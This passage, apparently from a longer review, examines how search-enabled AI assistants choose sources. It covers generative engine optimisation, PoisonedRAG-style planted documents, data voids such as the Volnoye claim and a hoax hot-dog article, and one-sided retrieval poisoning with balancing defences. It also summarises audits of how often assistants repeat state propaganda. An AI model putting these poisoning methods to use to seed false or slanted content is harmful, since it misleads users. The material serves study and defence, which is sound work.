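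Planted notes are hard to tell from real ones because people do change their minds. *CAPTURE* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that has recorded a user's preference for detailed technical explanations and then receives signs that the user wants short ones. The user may have become a manager, may want short answers only in some meetings, or may have opened a document that planted the new preference. Blocking every change from an untrusted source would stop some attacks, but would not help the assistant interpret a real change the user makes in ordinary conversation.

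## How assistants choose sources when they search the web

In July 2026, Russian state media reported that Russian troops had "liberated" Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British non-profit that studies disinformation, asked two language models with web search whether Russia had taken the village (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). One answer from Mistral Large began "Yes, as of August 2026, Russia has taken control of the village of Volnoye". The reports were only weeks old, so the model almost certainly got the claim from a search rather than from its training.

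Each step of a search, from the wording of the queries to the choice of passages, gives some publishers an advantage over others.

### From the question to a list of pages

An assistant first has to decide whether to search at all. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, breaks down the chance that an answer cites a particular page:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, given a search) × P(cited, given retrieval)

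In a study by Schulte and colleagues that Martinez describes, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs. If a page appeared in half of the searches and ChatGPT cited it half of the times it appeared, ChatGPT would cite it in only about 11% of all answers (0.422 × 0.5 × 0.5).

When an assistant searches the web, it rarely uses the user's own words. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded ChatGPT's search queries and the pages they returned. Its main comparison ran 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, 20 times each. GPT-5.5 Instant sent an average of 1.45 queries per answer and never reused the user's question unchanged. In about 70% of the runs on Chinese questions, it searched only in English, which presumably favors English-language pages.

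A slower mode, GPT-5.4 Thinking, sent almost 12 queries per answer, usually over several rounds. It restricted the search to a named website in 25.1% of first-round queries and 54.7% of later ones. The site names have to come from the model's training or from earlier results, which favours established sites over ones a campaign has just registered.

The search system then returns a list of candidate pages, which can differ greatly from ordinary search results. The first five pages of Google results contained only 6.4% of the pages that GPT-5.5 Instant cited and 22.8% of the websites it cited. The list also changes between runs. Across 20 runs of a question, 44.5% of the pages that came up appeared in only one run, and 7.7% appeared in at least 14. Websites varied less than individual pages because repeated searches often found different pages on the same site.

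Pages that came up in more runs were also more likely to be cited when they came up. A publisher with many pages on a subject may therefore do better than one with a single good page. But Jiang and colleagues only observed this pattern, and another factor, such as relevance, could make a page more likely both to come up and to be cited.

### From the list to the answer

GPT-5.5 Instant received about 23 main results per run and cited six or seven pages, including supporting pages that it grouped under another link. Excerpts from cited pages tended to be longer, with 16.9% having at least 500 characters, compared with 1.9% of those from uncited pages. A long excerpt may give the model a complete piece of evidence, or it may just be typical of certain kinds of site. Pages higher in the results were also more likely to be cited, although 19% of those below fifteenth place were still cited.

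Relevance to the question seems to matter more than signs of credibility. Martinez describes experiments in which Wan and colleagues altered pages that gave conflicting answers. The models strongly favoured pages that addressed the question directly, often over pages with scientific references or a neutral tone. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites a similar finding from newer systems, where a general score for a page's quality did little to predict the order of citations, while relevance to the query predicted it much better.

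Most of the sources that assistants cite are still credible. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) examined the sites that assistants draw on. According to Martinez, between 71.4% and 86.3% of the sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. On most subjects, credible pages are also the most relevant, so a model that selects for relevance usually picks credible sources too. This stops working when the only pages that address a question come from one side.

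### Generative engine optimisation

Companies practise GEO so that assistants will name their brands and link to their pages. *GEO* (2023), the paper that named the practice, found that rewriting a page could raise its visibility by up to 40%, and people in the industry often repeat that figure as a general promise.

In the experiment Martinez describes, researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries. They rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways. Their main score was a page's share of the words in the answer, with words near the beginning counting for more. Adding quotations raised the score from 19.3 to 27.2, a relative gain of 41%. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2 and citing sources to 24.6, while repeating keywords lowered it to 17.7.

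The researchers gave the model the page in every case, so the experiment did not test whether a search would have found it. The five shares add up to 100, so one page can gain only if others lose. When the researchers added cited sources to pages, the fifth result gained 115.1% and the first lost 30.3%. They also tried the method on Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, and found gains of up to 37%, but they uploaded the pages as files instead of letting Perplexity find them.

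Later tests were less encouraging for the industry. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) tried several rewriting methods on two tasks in six subject areas. By Martinez's count, only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject area gave a significant improvement, none of them in question answering. Moving a page higher in the search results had a much larger effect than rewriting it. The gains from rewriting also shrank as more publishers used the same methods.

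Rewriting a page can also make assistants cite it less. SAGEO Arena, a test system that Martinez describes, includes the search and ranking steps and uses 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries. When researchers optimised only the main text of pages, they appeared in the top 20 results about 9% less often, and the final answers cited them 6% less often. A rewritten page may suit the model better once retrieved, but match fewer searches.

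There is little evidence from real businesses. Watanabe and Nakayashiki, also in the survey, studied a website that had optimised some of its pages for AI answers. Visits from ChatGPT to those pages rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the other pages also rose 3.5-fold, because more people were using ChatGPT. After allowing for this growth, the researchers estimated that optimisation had multiplied visits by 1.82, but one of their checks suggested that the result could be due to chance.

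These results make it less likely that a political campaign can gain much influence through style alone. The statistics and confident tone that Miller noted on the Foundation to Battle Injustice's pages may help a little once a model has the text, but relevance and search ranking matter more. Text designed to manipulate the model can have larger effects than ordinary rewriting. In experiments by Nestaas and colleagues, cited by Martinez, such text raised the share of answers recommending an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%.

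### Planted text in a laboratory database

*PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 security paper, reports the best-known experiment on planted documents. The researchers added five false texts for each target question to a database of millions of texts. About 90% of the answers then contained the false reply the researchers had chosen. The system gave the model five texts per question, so all five could be planted.

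The open web is harder to manipulate than that database. The researchers put their texts straight into the collection, whereas a campaign has to get a search engine to find its pages and rank them above others. They also knew each question in advance. A real assistant rewrites the question, often differently each time, and its list of pages changes between runs. Search engines consider a site's reputation and links and try to remove spam. Other publishers can also respond to a false story, which nobody could do in the fixed database. The experiment also used models that are now old, and current assistants often compare sources or mention that a claim comes from one side.

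The experiment is still useful because it shows what can happen when planted text fills a model's input. Doing that through web search would be very hard on a well-covered subject, but a single article may be enough on a neglected one.

### Why data voids matter most in search

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* that a planted page faces less competition when a search index holds little authoritative content on the subject.

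Search systems rank pages against one another, so some page comes first even when all of them are poor. If an assistant reads the top ten results, 20 campaign pages on a subject may not get a single place when 500 reputable pages also cover it, but they can fill all ten when no other pages do. A claim usually has to appear in many training documents before a model picks it up, but in a search one page can be enough to influence an answer, and it can do so within a day.

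In February 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain showed that AI assistants can repeat a false claim from a single website with little traffic. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had published a deliberately silly article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that had never taken place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking. Germain writes in his BBC article, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, that the trick took 20 minutes.

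Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT e Gemini si bevono le bufale online, la dimostrazione* reports that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled by Germain's hoax article about hot-dog-eating journalists. Some of the other assistants' answers suggested that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, and the assistants then took it more seriously. This was an informal test of one claim with nothing at stake, and a search could find no other page on the subject because nobody else had written about it.

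Chatbots can also repeat false news when there is little reliable coverage of a subject. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) compares two subjects from NewsGuard's tests of ten chatbots. News organisations had covered the massacre of civilians in Bucha in many languages, and every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. But several chatbots repeated an invented story about a Danish pilot, Jepp Hansen, dying in a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Before the story spread, the only Jepp Hansen mentioned online was an obscure Danish immigrant to America in the nineteenth century.

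An invented event almost always starts in a data void, because reporters don't write articles about things that haven't happened. Whoever makes up the event can also choose a name or place that few other pages mention. The void lasts until a journalist or fact-checker notices the story and publishes a correction.

### The answers about Volnoye

GDI tested two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, on such voids. It chose claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered, and collected 128 answers from each model.

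| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Of those, passed no judgement | 12% | 32% |

The last row shows what remains after the two rows above it. In the first row, an answer counts as repeating a claim even if it then rejects it, so 70% is not an error rate. As a share of all 128 answers, Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% and Mistral in about 34%.

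Claude repeated the claim that Russia had captured Volnoye, but attributed it to Russia's Ministry of Defence, which had announced the capture on 19 July. It added that every report it had found came from the Russian state outlets Sputnik and TASS, both citing the ministry. It also said it had found no confirmation from Ukrainian officials or from two independent sources that track the war, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) and DeepState.

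GDI asked Mistral the same question eight times and got a different answer each time. Some answers presented the capture of Volnoye as fact, and others attributed the claim to the ministry without comment. Another attributed the claim, warned that Russia sometimes exaggerates its gains and recommended checking ISW or DeepState. One said there was no evidence of the capture, because ISW's assessments did not list Volnoye among the places Russia had recently captured.

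That last answer depended on noticing that ISW's list of captured places doesn't mention Volnoye. A search for the village is unlikely to find that list. The best match is the ministry's announcement, which names the village and answers the question directly. An assistant therefore has to look beyond that match, for example by searching for recent front-line maps, and it may do so in one run but not in the next.

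Claude read more pages per answer than Mistral, including more from Russian state-aligned and sanctioned sites, but based its answers on fewer of them, so reading a state outlet did not always lead to repeating it uncritically. Some of Claude's searches produced no visible citations. Counting links alone would have missed part of what influenced its answers, so GDI had to read them to work out where their claims came from.

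GDI's percentages don't apply to ordinary questions because its test, like the Demos test, concentrated on subjects where models are weakest. If GDI repeated every question eight times, as it did for Volnoye, its 128 answers also cover only 16 questions.

Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has likewise found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. In NPR's own test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a false story than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or both the sources and the failures may have been more common on subjects with little good coverage.

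### Excluding known sites

A company can block its assistant from using particular websites. GDI tested this on Claude with a list of 191 sites, comparing 34 answers produced without the list to 34 matching answers with it. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the answers without the list and one of the answers with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the disputed claim was similar, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. GDI considers the sample too small to show whether the list makes a difference.

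Even a larger test might find little effect on agreement, because blocking listed sites misses copies on other sites, both in search and in training data. Sadeghi describes a NewsGuard audit in May 2025 in which some chatbots had stopped citing the Pravda network but still repeated its stories, citing other Russian propaganda sites instead. Removing pages also doesn't fill the void. With the main Russian sites gone, a model asked about Volnoye may find the same announcement on a minor site, or no relevant page, and it still has no page that contradicts the claim.

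Exclusion keeps an assistant from sending readers to sanctioned outlets or lending them its authority. It also makes a campaign harder to run, because its operators have to set up new sites or persuade others to carry their material. But exclusion is a drawback when the question is about what a government has claimed. Claude, for example, could explain that all the reports on Volnoye came from Russian state media only because it had read them.

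NewsGuard reports a much better result for its own filters. In *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection*, a NewsGuard executive says that adding two sets of the company's data to commercial models "completely eliminated" false claims on a set of Russian stories. NewsGuard sells data for this purpose, so an independent test would be more convincing. A filter that includes corrections of known false stories does more than exclude sites, but it can't correct a story that nobody has checked yet.

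Somebody also has to decide which sites go on a list. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI's Aura Safety Check Can Block Your Site From ChatGPT Browsing* reports that OpenAI already uses a central check to prevent ChatGPT's live search from opening certain sites. OpenAI says its blocks are for security, safety and compliance. According to the article, the check has also blocked well-established companies, including a large media publisher, and site owners have no public way to find out why or to appeal. Identifying propaganda sites would take more judgement than identifying sites with malware, and mistakes could block legitimate outlets. Martinez warns that strict filters against promotional content could also penalise small publishers that honestly describe their own products.

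### Labelling sources

An assistant can also keep the pages but tell the reader who published them. GDI does not object to assistants citing a hostile state's outlet if they name the source and give context. Naming the source is not enough on its own. The Mistral answer that began with "Yes" named the Russian Ministry of Defence, but a reader would still have concluded that the village had fallen.

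A useful label explains how the source bears on the claim. When NPR asked how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition for the president's resignation, ChatGPT replied that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. The position of the warning also matters. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. Wack doubted that a warning helps much when readers have to scroll past so much false material to reach it.

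A label based on the apparent publisher would have made the Le Point story look more reliable, because the story came from a video that imitated the magazine. Labels work best for outlets like TASS that publish under their own names.

Developers can also label the passages a model reads before it writes its answer. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, relevance influenced the models more than signs of credibility did, so a label might have little effect unless developers also train or instruct the model to use it. GDI tested excluding sites but not labelling passages, so the two methods can't yet be compared on the same questions.

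### Reliable coverage of neglected topics

Of these defences, only publishing reliable material shrinks the void. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* collected 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabricated stories from eight influence operations. The models rejected the stories in 81% of answers and repeated them in 3%, while the other 16% would have left a reader unsure whether the story was true. When at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked a story, the models rejected it 93% of the time, compared with 76% for the other stories.

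The comparison probably exaggerates what a fact-check does by itself. Fact-checkers tend to pick stories that have already attracted attention, which other journalists have probably covered too. However, the researchers found that a single published fact-check could move a model from hedging to rejecting a claim outright. Their exploratory analysis suggests that this happens mainly through training data. If so, some of the benefit arrives only with the next model, although a fact-check that appears in search results may help sooner.

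Supplying good evidence directly also seems to work. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the American fact-checker PolitiFact. The models did poorly on their own, and giving them selected evidence helped. Someone would still have to produce that evidence for a subject nobody has investigated.

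News organisations can help by letting AI search systems read their work. Many block AI crawlers because they don't want companies to train on their articles. But OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and search, as Search Engine Journal notes, so a publisher can block the training crawler and still allow the search crawler. A publisher that blocks both keeps its articles, including its corrections, out of the search results.

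An assistant can use a correction that isn't in the user's language. Mike Caulfield, who researches digital literacy at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR about conspiracy theories whose only existing rebuttal was in Turkish. The chatbot found the rebuttal and explained it to him.

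## How true but one-sided sources tilt an answer

An assistant can find plenty of accurate pages on a subject and still give a slanted answer if those pages all favor the same side. A fact-checker would find no errors, so the slant becomes visible only when someone asks many questions and counts how many answers favor each side.

### Measuring the lean

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, did this for questions on public controversies, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription. A separate model marked each answer +1 if it supported the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it did neither. The stance score s is the average mark:

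s = (sum of the marks) / (number of valid answers)

If five answers out of ten are in favour, three are neutral and two are against, the score is (5 − 2)/10 = +0.3. The team left out refusals, answers that a content filter had blocked and answers for which the judging model's verdict was unreadable. Counting these as 0 would make a system look more balanced just because it refused more often.

A system would score 0 if its answers strongly favored half the proposals and strongly opposed the other half, so a score near 0 does not mean that each answer is balanced. The change in the score after someone adds documents is therefore more informative than the score itself.

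The amount of added material also needs a measure. If a database holds N documents arguing about a topic and someone adds n more, the poisoning share is

r = n / (N + n).

Adding seven documents to 30 existing ones makes the new ones 7/37, or 18.9%, of the documents on that subject. This share excludes documents in the database on other subjects. Yang and colleagues used a database of about 52,000 documents, so even their largest addition, 294 documents, was less than 0.6% of the total.

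### Adding accurate documents for one side

The experiment used 210 questions on 42 topics. The existing arguments came from ProCon, a website that collects the case for and against various policies. A language model wrote 588 short documents from material like this, with seven for and seven against on each topic. Two people checked 252 of the documents and concluded that they all clearly argued one side and made claims that their sources supported.

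The team added documents supporting one side at a time. For each question, the system retrieved the five best-matching documents, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an answer from them.

| Documents added per topic | Average poisoning share | Score after adding supporting documents | Score after adding opposing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
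| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

With no documents added, the score was +0.043, meaning supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by nine. Adding seven supporting documents per topic raised that lead to 78, out of 209 valid answers. Adding seven opposing documents per topic instead put the opposing answers ahead by 68. The effect of the smallest dose is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for its score of +0.115 runs from +0.014 to +0.215, which includes the +0.043 measured with no documents added.

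The added documents could slant answers without displacing all the others. At the largest dose, the five documents the model received included an average of 1.7 planted ones when the team planted supporting documents, and 1.4 when it planted opposing ones. In the *PoisonedRAG* experiment, by contrast, planted texts could fill all five places. The planted documents made up less than a fifth of the documents on the topic but about a third of the model's input. They were similar in length and kept closely to the subject, which may have helped the search system match them to the questions.

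Four other models, from DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot and Meta, also moved towards the planted side. At the largest dose, their scores ranged from +0.318 to +0.495 with supporting documents and from −0.095 to −0.424 with opposing ones. The paper gives no scores for these models with a clean database, so some of the lean in either direction could be their own. Comparing each model's scores with the two poisoned databases largely removes this problem, because the model's own lean affects both. The gap was about 0.8 for three models and 0.41 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, which also had the most refused and blocked answers.

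One-sided selection may not explain the whole shift, because forceful wording could also move an answer, and the experiment did not separate its effect from that of the choice of arguments. One planted document said that expert consensus "condemns the alternative" to voting machines with a paper trail, and the planted text on this question also used words such as "disaster" and "nonstarter". The checkers judged accuracy by comparing each document with the ProCon passage behind it, so an "accurate" document was faithful to a passage that was itself written to argue a position.

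### What the test did not let models do

The instructions required each model to answer directly in three to five sentences, using only the retrieved documents. They also prohibited it from refusing, asking for more information or saying that the documents were insufficient. The model received the text of each document without a title, so it usually could not identify the publisher.

These conditions rule out the best responses that current assistants give to one-sided sources. When the Global Disinformation Index asked about Volnoye, Claude pointed out that every report it had found came from Russian state media. A public assistant can also search again or use what it learned in training. The scores therefore show how far sources can move an answer when the model has little other information. They apply better to chatbots that companies restrict to a fixed collection of documents than to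 ChatGPT or Gemini.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, report an even larger effect on smaller models. They also used questions from ProCon and measured how often a system built on Qwen3 8B, an open model, gave answers with a negative tone. The rate rose from 6% without planted text to 60% with it, normally with just one planted text per question. Two earlier methods, including Topic-FlipRAG, raised the rate to 10% at most. The team found that such earlier methods lose much of their reported effect in systems that split documents into short passages, as most working systems do.

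The 60% figure is based on tone, so it is not comparable with a stance score. A program that detects tone can mark an answer supporting a new law as negative because the answer dwells on the harm the law would prevent. Hu and colleagues also did not require the planted text to be accurate, so their result shows that retrieved text can slant an answer, but not that true statements are enough to do so.

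### Balancing the documents

Yang and colleagues' defence changes which documents reach the model. After the search, a small classifier labels the top 20 documents as for, against or neutral. The software then follows a fixed rule, selecting the two highest-ranked documents on each side and the highest-ranked neutral one. If the top 20 has too few of one kind, the software looks as far down as rank 50, then fills any places still empty by rank. The defence also adds a note to the prompt saying that the documents may over-represent one side and that the model should weigh the strongest evidence on each.

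The team tested the two parts separately. These are the scores for Claude Opus 4.8 at a poisoning share of 18.9%:

| Defence | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balancing only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The instruction alone removed about a third of the slant in one direction and a tenth in the other. It could not supply arguments missing from the documents. Most of the reduction came from balancing, and the two together brought the scores close to 0. The other four models' scores also ended up between −0.034 and +0.063. At the smallest dose, the defence moved scores the same way, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

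Balancing works without identifying which documents someone planted. On average, about one of the five documents was still planted after balancing. The team compared it with a common method that picks documents that differ in content. That method let through slightly fewer planted documents, but when the planted ones were opposing, the score was −0.148, compared with +0.038 for balancing. Five documents can make different arguments and still all be on the same side. When the planted documents were supporting, the two methods did not clearly differ.

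The defence depends on the classifier, which labelled about 90% of the planted documents correctly. On a question about electronic voting machines, two planted documents supported the machines by attacking online voting. The classifier mislabelled both as opposing the machines, so they filled both of the "against" places. The model received four supporting documents and no opposing ones, and the number of planted documents rose from three to four.

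The defence adds little delay. Labelling 20 documents took about 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor, or 1.5% of the time the model needed to write an answer. The defence also helped when nobody had added anything to the database. In a blind comparison, a grading model rated the answers' coverage of relevant arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with the defence and 4.0 without it. The defence hardly changed how well the sources supported the answers.

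### When equal numbers mislead

Yang and colleagues chose questions without a widely accepted answer, so giving each side two documents was reasonable. But many claims in influence campaigns concern questions that do have one. Suppose someone asks whether Russian soldiers killed civilians in Bucha, and 48 of the top 50 search results describe the killings while two deny them. Under the rule, the model would receive both denials and only three of the other 48 results, including one that takes the place of a neutral document because none is available. The denials would make up 40% of the model's input, despite being only 4% of the search results.

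A defence against one kind of campaign could therefore help another. Under the rule, two pages anywhere in the top 50 can be enough for a campaign that would otherwise have to get its pages into the top five. The added instruction offers some protection because it asks for a balanced answer only if the question is "genuinely contested", but the model would judge that from documents that make the question look contested.

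Journalists call this problem false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of media bias, defines it as presenting opposing views as equally credible even when clear evidence or consensus supports one of them. It notes that interest groups can exploit reporters' wish to be fair, and quotes a tobacco executive on the usefulness of doubt. *A dangerous balancing act*, an essay on science reporting, describes false balance as a bias that usually comes from trying to avoid bias.

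In September 2025, the US president warned against taking paracetamol during pregnancy, citing a supposed link to autism. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of the evidence and its media coverage, criticises reports that presented the president's warning and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. An AI assistant that always used two documents for a claim and two against it would make the same mistake whenever the evidence strongly favoured one side.

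One alternative is to give each position as much weight as its evidence deserves. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* explains that reporters who do this find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell readers, without hiding that other positions exist. The reporters do not have to decide what is true. Earlier studies found that newspaper articles written this way can reduce the damage that misleading reports do to readers' beliefs.

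An assistant would need a way to work out the weights. It cannot count pages, because a campaign can produce any number of them. It could count only sources with a good reputation, but then somebody has to rate the sources, and people would dispute the ratings just as they dispute lists of excluded sites. The main attraction of equal quotas is that nobody has to rate sources, but someone must first decide which questions are open.

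In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to present several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus", and to stay factually accurate on sensitive topics. Companies that build products on Claude can turn off balanced perspectives, for instance in a debate-practice tool, so a one-sided answer in such a product may be deliberate. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026), a review of how researchers define perspective in text, similarly argues that diversity is valuable when it reflects the range of informed views, and warns against treating fringe positions as just another view.

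Many political questions involve both facts and values. For example, the safety of selling birth control pills without a prescription is mostly a medical question, so evidence should decide how much weight each answer gets. But whether parents should have a say when a teenager buys them is a question of values, and a balanced answer makes more sense there. A quota that treats the whole subject as one dispute for or against would handle both questions the same way.

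Models do not necessarily slide into false balance by themselves. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined how three models responded to prompts that expressed increasing scepticism about science. None retreated towards false balance, and Llama asserted the scientific consensus more often under pressure. However, the pressure came from the prompts, and a model may respond differently when half of its sources deny the consensus.

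### Framing that a single score misses

A stance score records only whether an answer ends up for or against something. Here are two invented answers to the question of whether colleges should require standardised tests.

> Supporters say that the tests let colleges compare applicants from different schools. Critics say that they favour families who can pay for coaching.

> The tests favour families who can pay for coaching. Defenders of the testing industry insist that colleges need some way to compare applicants.

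Both answers mention the same two arguments and neither gives a verdict, so a coder could give both a stance score of 0. But the lower answer starts with the criticism and states it as fact. It attributes the reply to "defenders of the testing industry", which suggests a financial motive, and the word "insist" makes them sound stubborn. If an assistant moved from the upper version to the lower one over several releases, its stance score might not change.

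*Structuring the Space of Perspectives* separates four choices that newspapers make: which topics to cover, which arguments to use, how to frame events and what stance to take. Language models convey a perspective through similar choices, although nobody makes them deliberately. A stance score measures only the fourth choice. The invented Crimea answer took no position on the annexation, but it favoured Russia's account by leaving out the Russian soldiers.

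Omissions are hard to measure because a checker has to know what could have been included. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used a language model to sort omissions from 500 English and 500 Chinese news articles into eight common types. These include leaving out background, responsibility for events, the views of people affected and the political motives behind an action. Coders can use a list like this to look for specific kinds of omission.

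Labels can imply a position without stating it, as "annexed" and "rejoined" do. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) recommends neutral terms where possible, but explains why wording is difficult to score. Comparing only the length of answers to opposing requests would miss more persuasive language in one of them. Almost every model would fail a test that required words such as "although" to appear in the same place in both answers, because wording varies even between balanced answers.

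The source a claim is attributed to can also affect how a model treats it. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had models rate their agreement with statements, first with no source and then with the statements attributed to different sources. The attribution systematically changed their ratings. A retrieved argument might therefore have more or less influence on an answer depending on the name attached to it. Yang and colleagues' test could not show this because it removed the titles.

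Some framing comes from the model itself. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries by 27 models with summaries written by people. Framing was often more common in the models' summaries, especially on science and public health. Other models supplied most of the framing labels, which the researchers calibrated against 320 examples labelled by experts. Before blaming a source for an answer's slant, an investigator would therefore have to check that the slant was already in the pages the assistant retrieved.

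Scoring several features separately catches more than a single number does. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. A model grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the assistant's own
- covering one side more than the other
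- refusing without good reason

OpenAI says an answer can be biased "even when individual facts are correct". The most common faults it found were stating opinions, covering viewpoints unevenly and amplifying the user's language. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias, but most conversations are not about politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. The test left out web search, so it did not cover bias from pages ChatGPT retrieved.

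## How often deployed assistants repeat campaign material

Researchers audit an assistant by asking it a fixed set of questions and classifying the answers. They test finished products on the live web, so, unlike Yang and colleagues, they cannot control which documents the model reads. Since early 2025, at least nine teams have audited assistants for claims or sources linked to Russia and other governments. Their headline figures range from 5% to 70%, but the teams asked different kinds of questions and counted different things.

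### Tests with false claims

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard tested ten assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question worded as if the claim were true, and as a request meant to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the assistant's safeguards. The assistants repeated the false claim in 33.6% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.2% and did neither in 18.2%.

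The 33.6% figure is a poor guide to how often assistants repeat false claims in ordinary use. A third of the prompts were requests that few users would make, and NewsGuard gave no separate results for the three wordings. It also counted answers that repeated a claim with only a note of caution.

The figure also doesn't show that assistants got the claims from the Pravda network. Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda page with a false story, and some of those rejected the claim, so at least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a claim had no such link. Two of the ten assistants never show sources, which explains some of the missing links. But Pravda sites republish material from elsewhere, so an assistant could also have found the same claim in another source.

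*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower figures from a test on 22 April 2025. The team gave 13 English prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's audit, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. The team ran every prompt on each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, producing 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

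Two-thirds of the answers supporting a false claim came from Gemini, while almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Of the other 30 answers with Pravda links, about two-thirds warned readers that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. The rest presented the Pravda site as one source among "conflicting reports".

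The team also measured how much the answers varied by chance, using a quantity called Hamming loss. For two runs of the same chatbot, it is

H = (number of prompts on which the two runs got different codes) / (number of prompts).

H for support of false claims averaged 0.03 to 0.04 for three of the chatbots and 0.17 for Gemini. Because repeated runs usually gave the same result, the 416 answers contain less information than 416 independent answers would. Each prompt produced 32 answers, so replacing one prompt that fooled no chatbot with one that always fooled all four would have raised the rate from 5% to almost 13%.

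Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and coding scheme, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it. The last criticism is only partly fair, because NewsGuard's scoring rules put clear rebuttals in a separate category. It could only have grouped in flagged answers that repeated the claim with a caution.

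In July 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard compared six chatbots with search engines. They wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots pointed out the error.

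NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened with an accurate reply, analysed the claim or its sources correctly, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. NPR then compared them with search engines by how often each completely failed to challenge a story. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. Even with this lenient rule, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots. However, one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised their average failure rate.

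The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both, though they still debunked most of the stories. Google's summaries usually succeeded, Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. It had also updated some of its answers since the test, and Bing no longer shows a summary for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft. Anyone who repeated the same questions later could therefore overestimate how much the products had improved in general.

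### Counting links to state media

An assistant can reject a false story and still cite a state outlet, so some teams count the sources assistants cite instead of the false claims they repeat. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) took this approach for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek each answered 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source linked to the Russian state. This category included official bodies, outlets such as RT, and sites that researchers have tied to Russian intelligence or covert campaigns.

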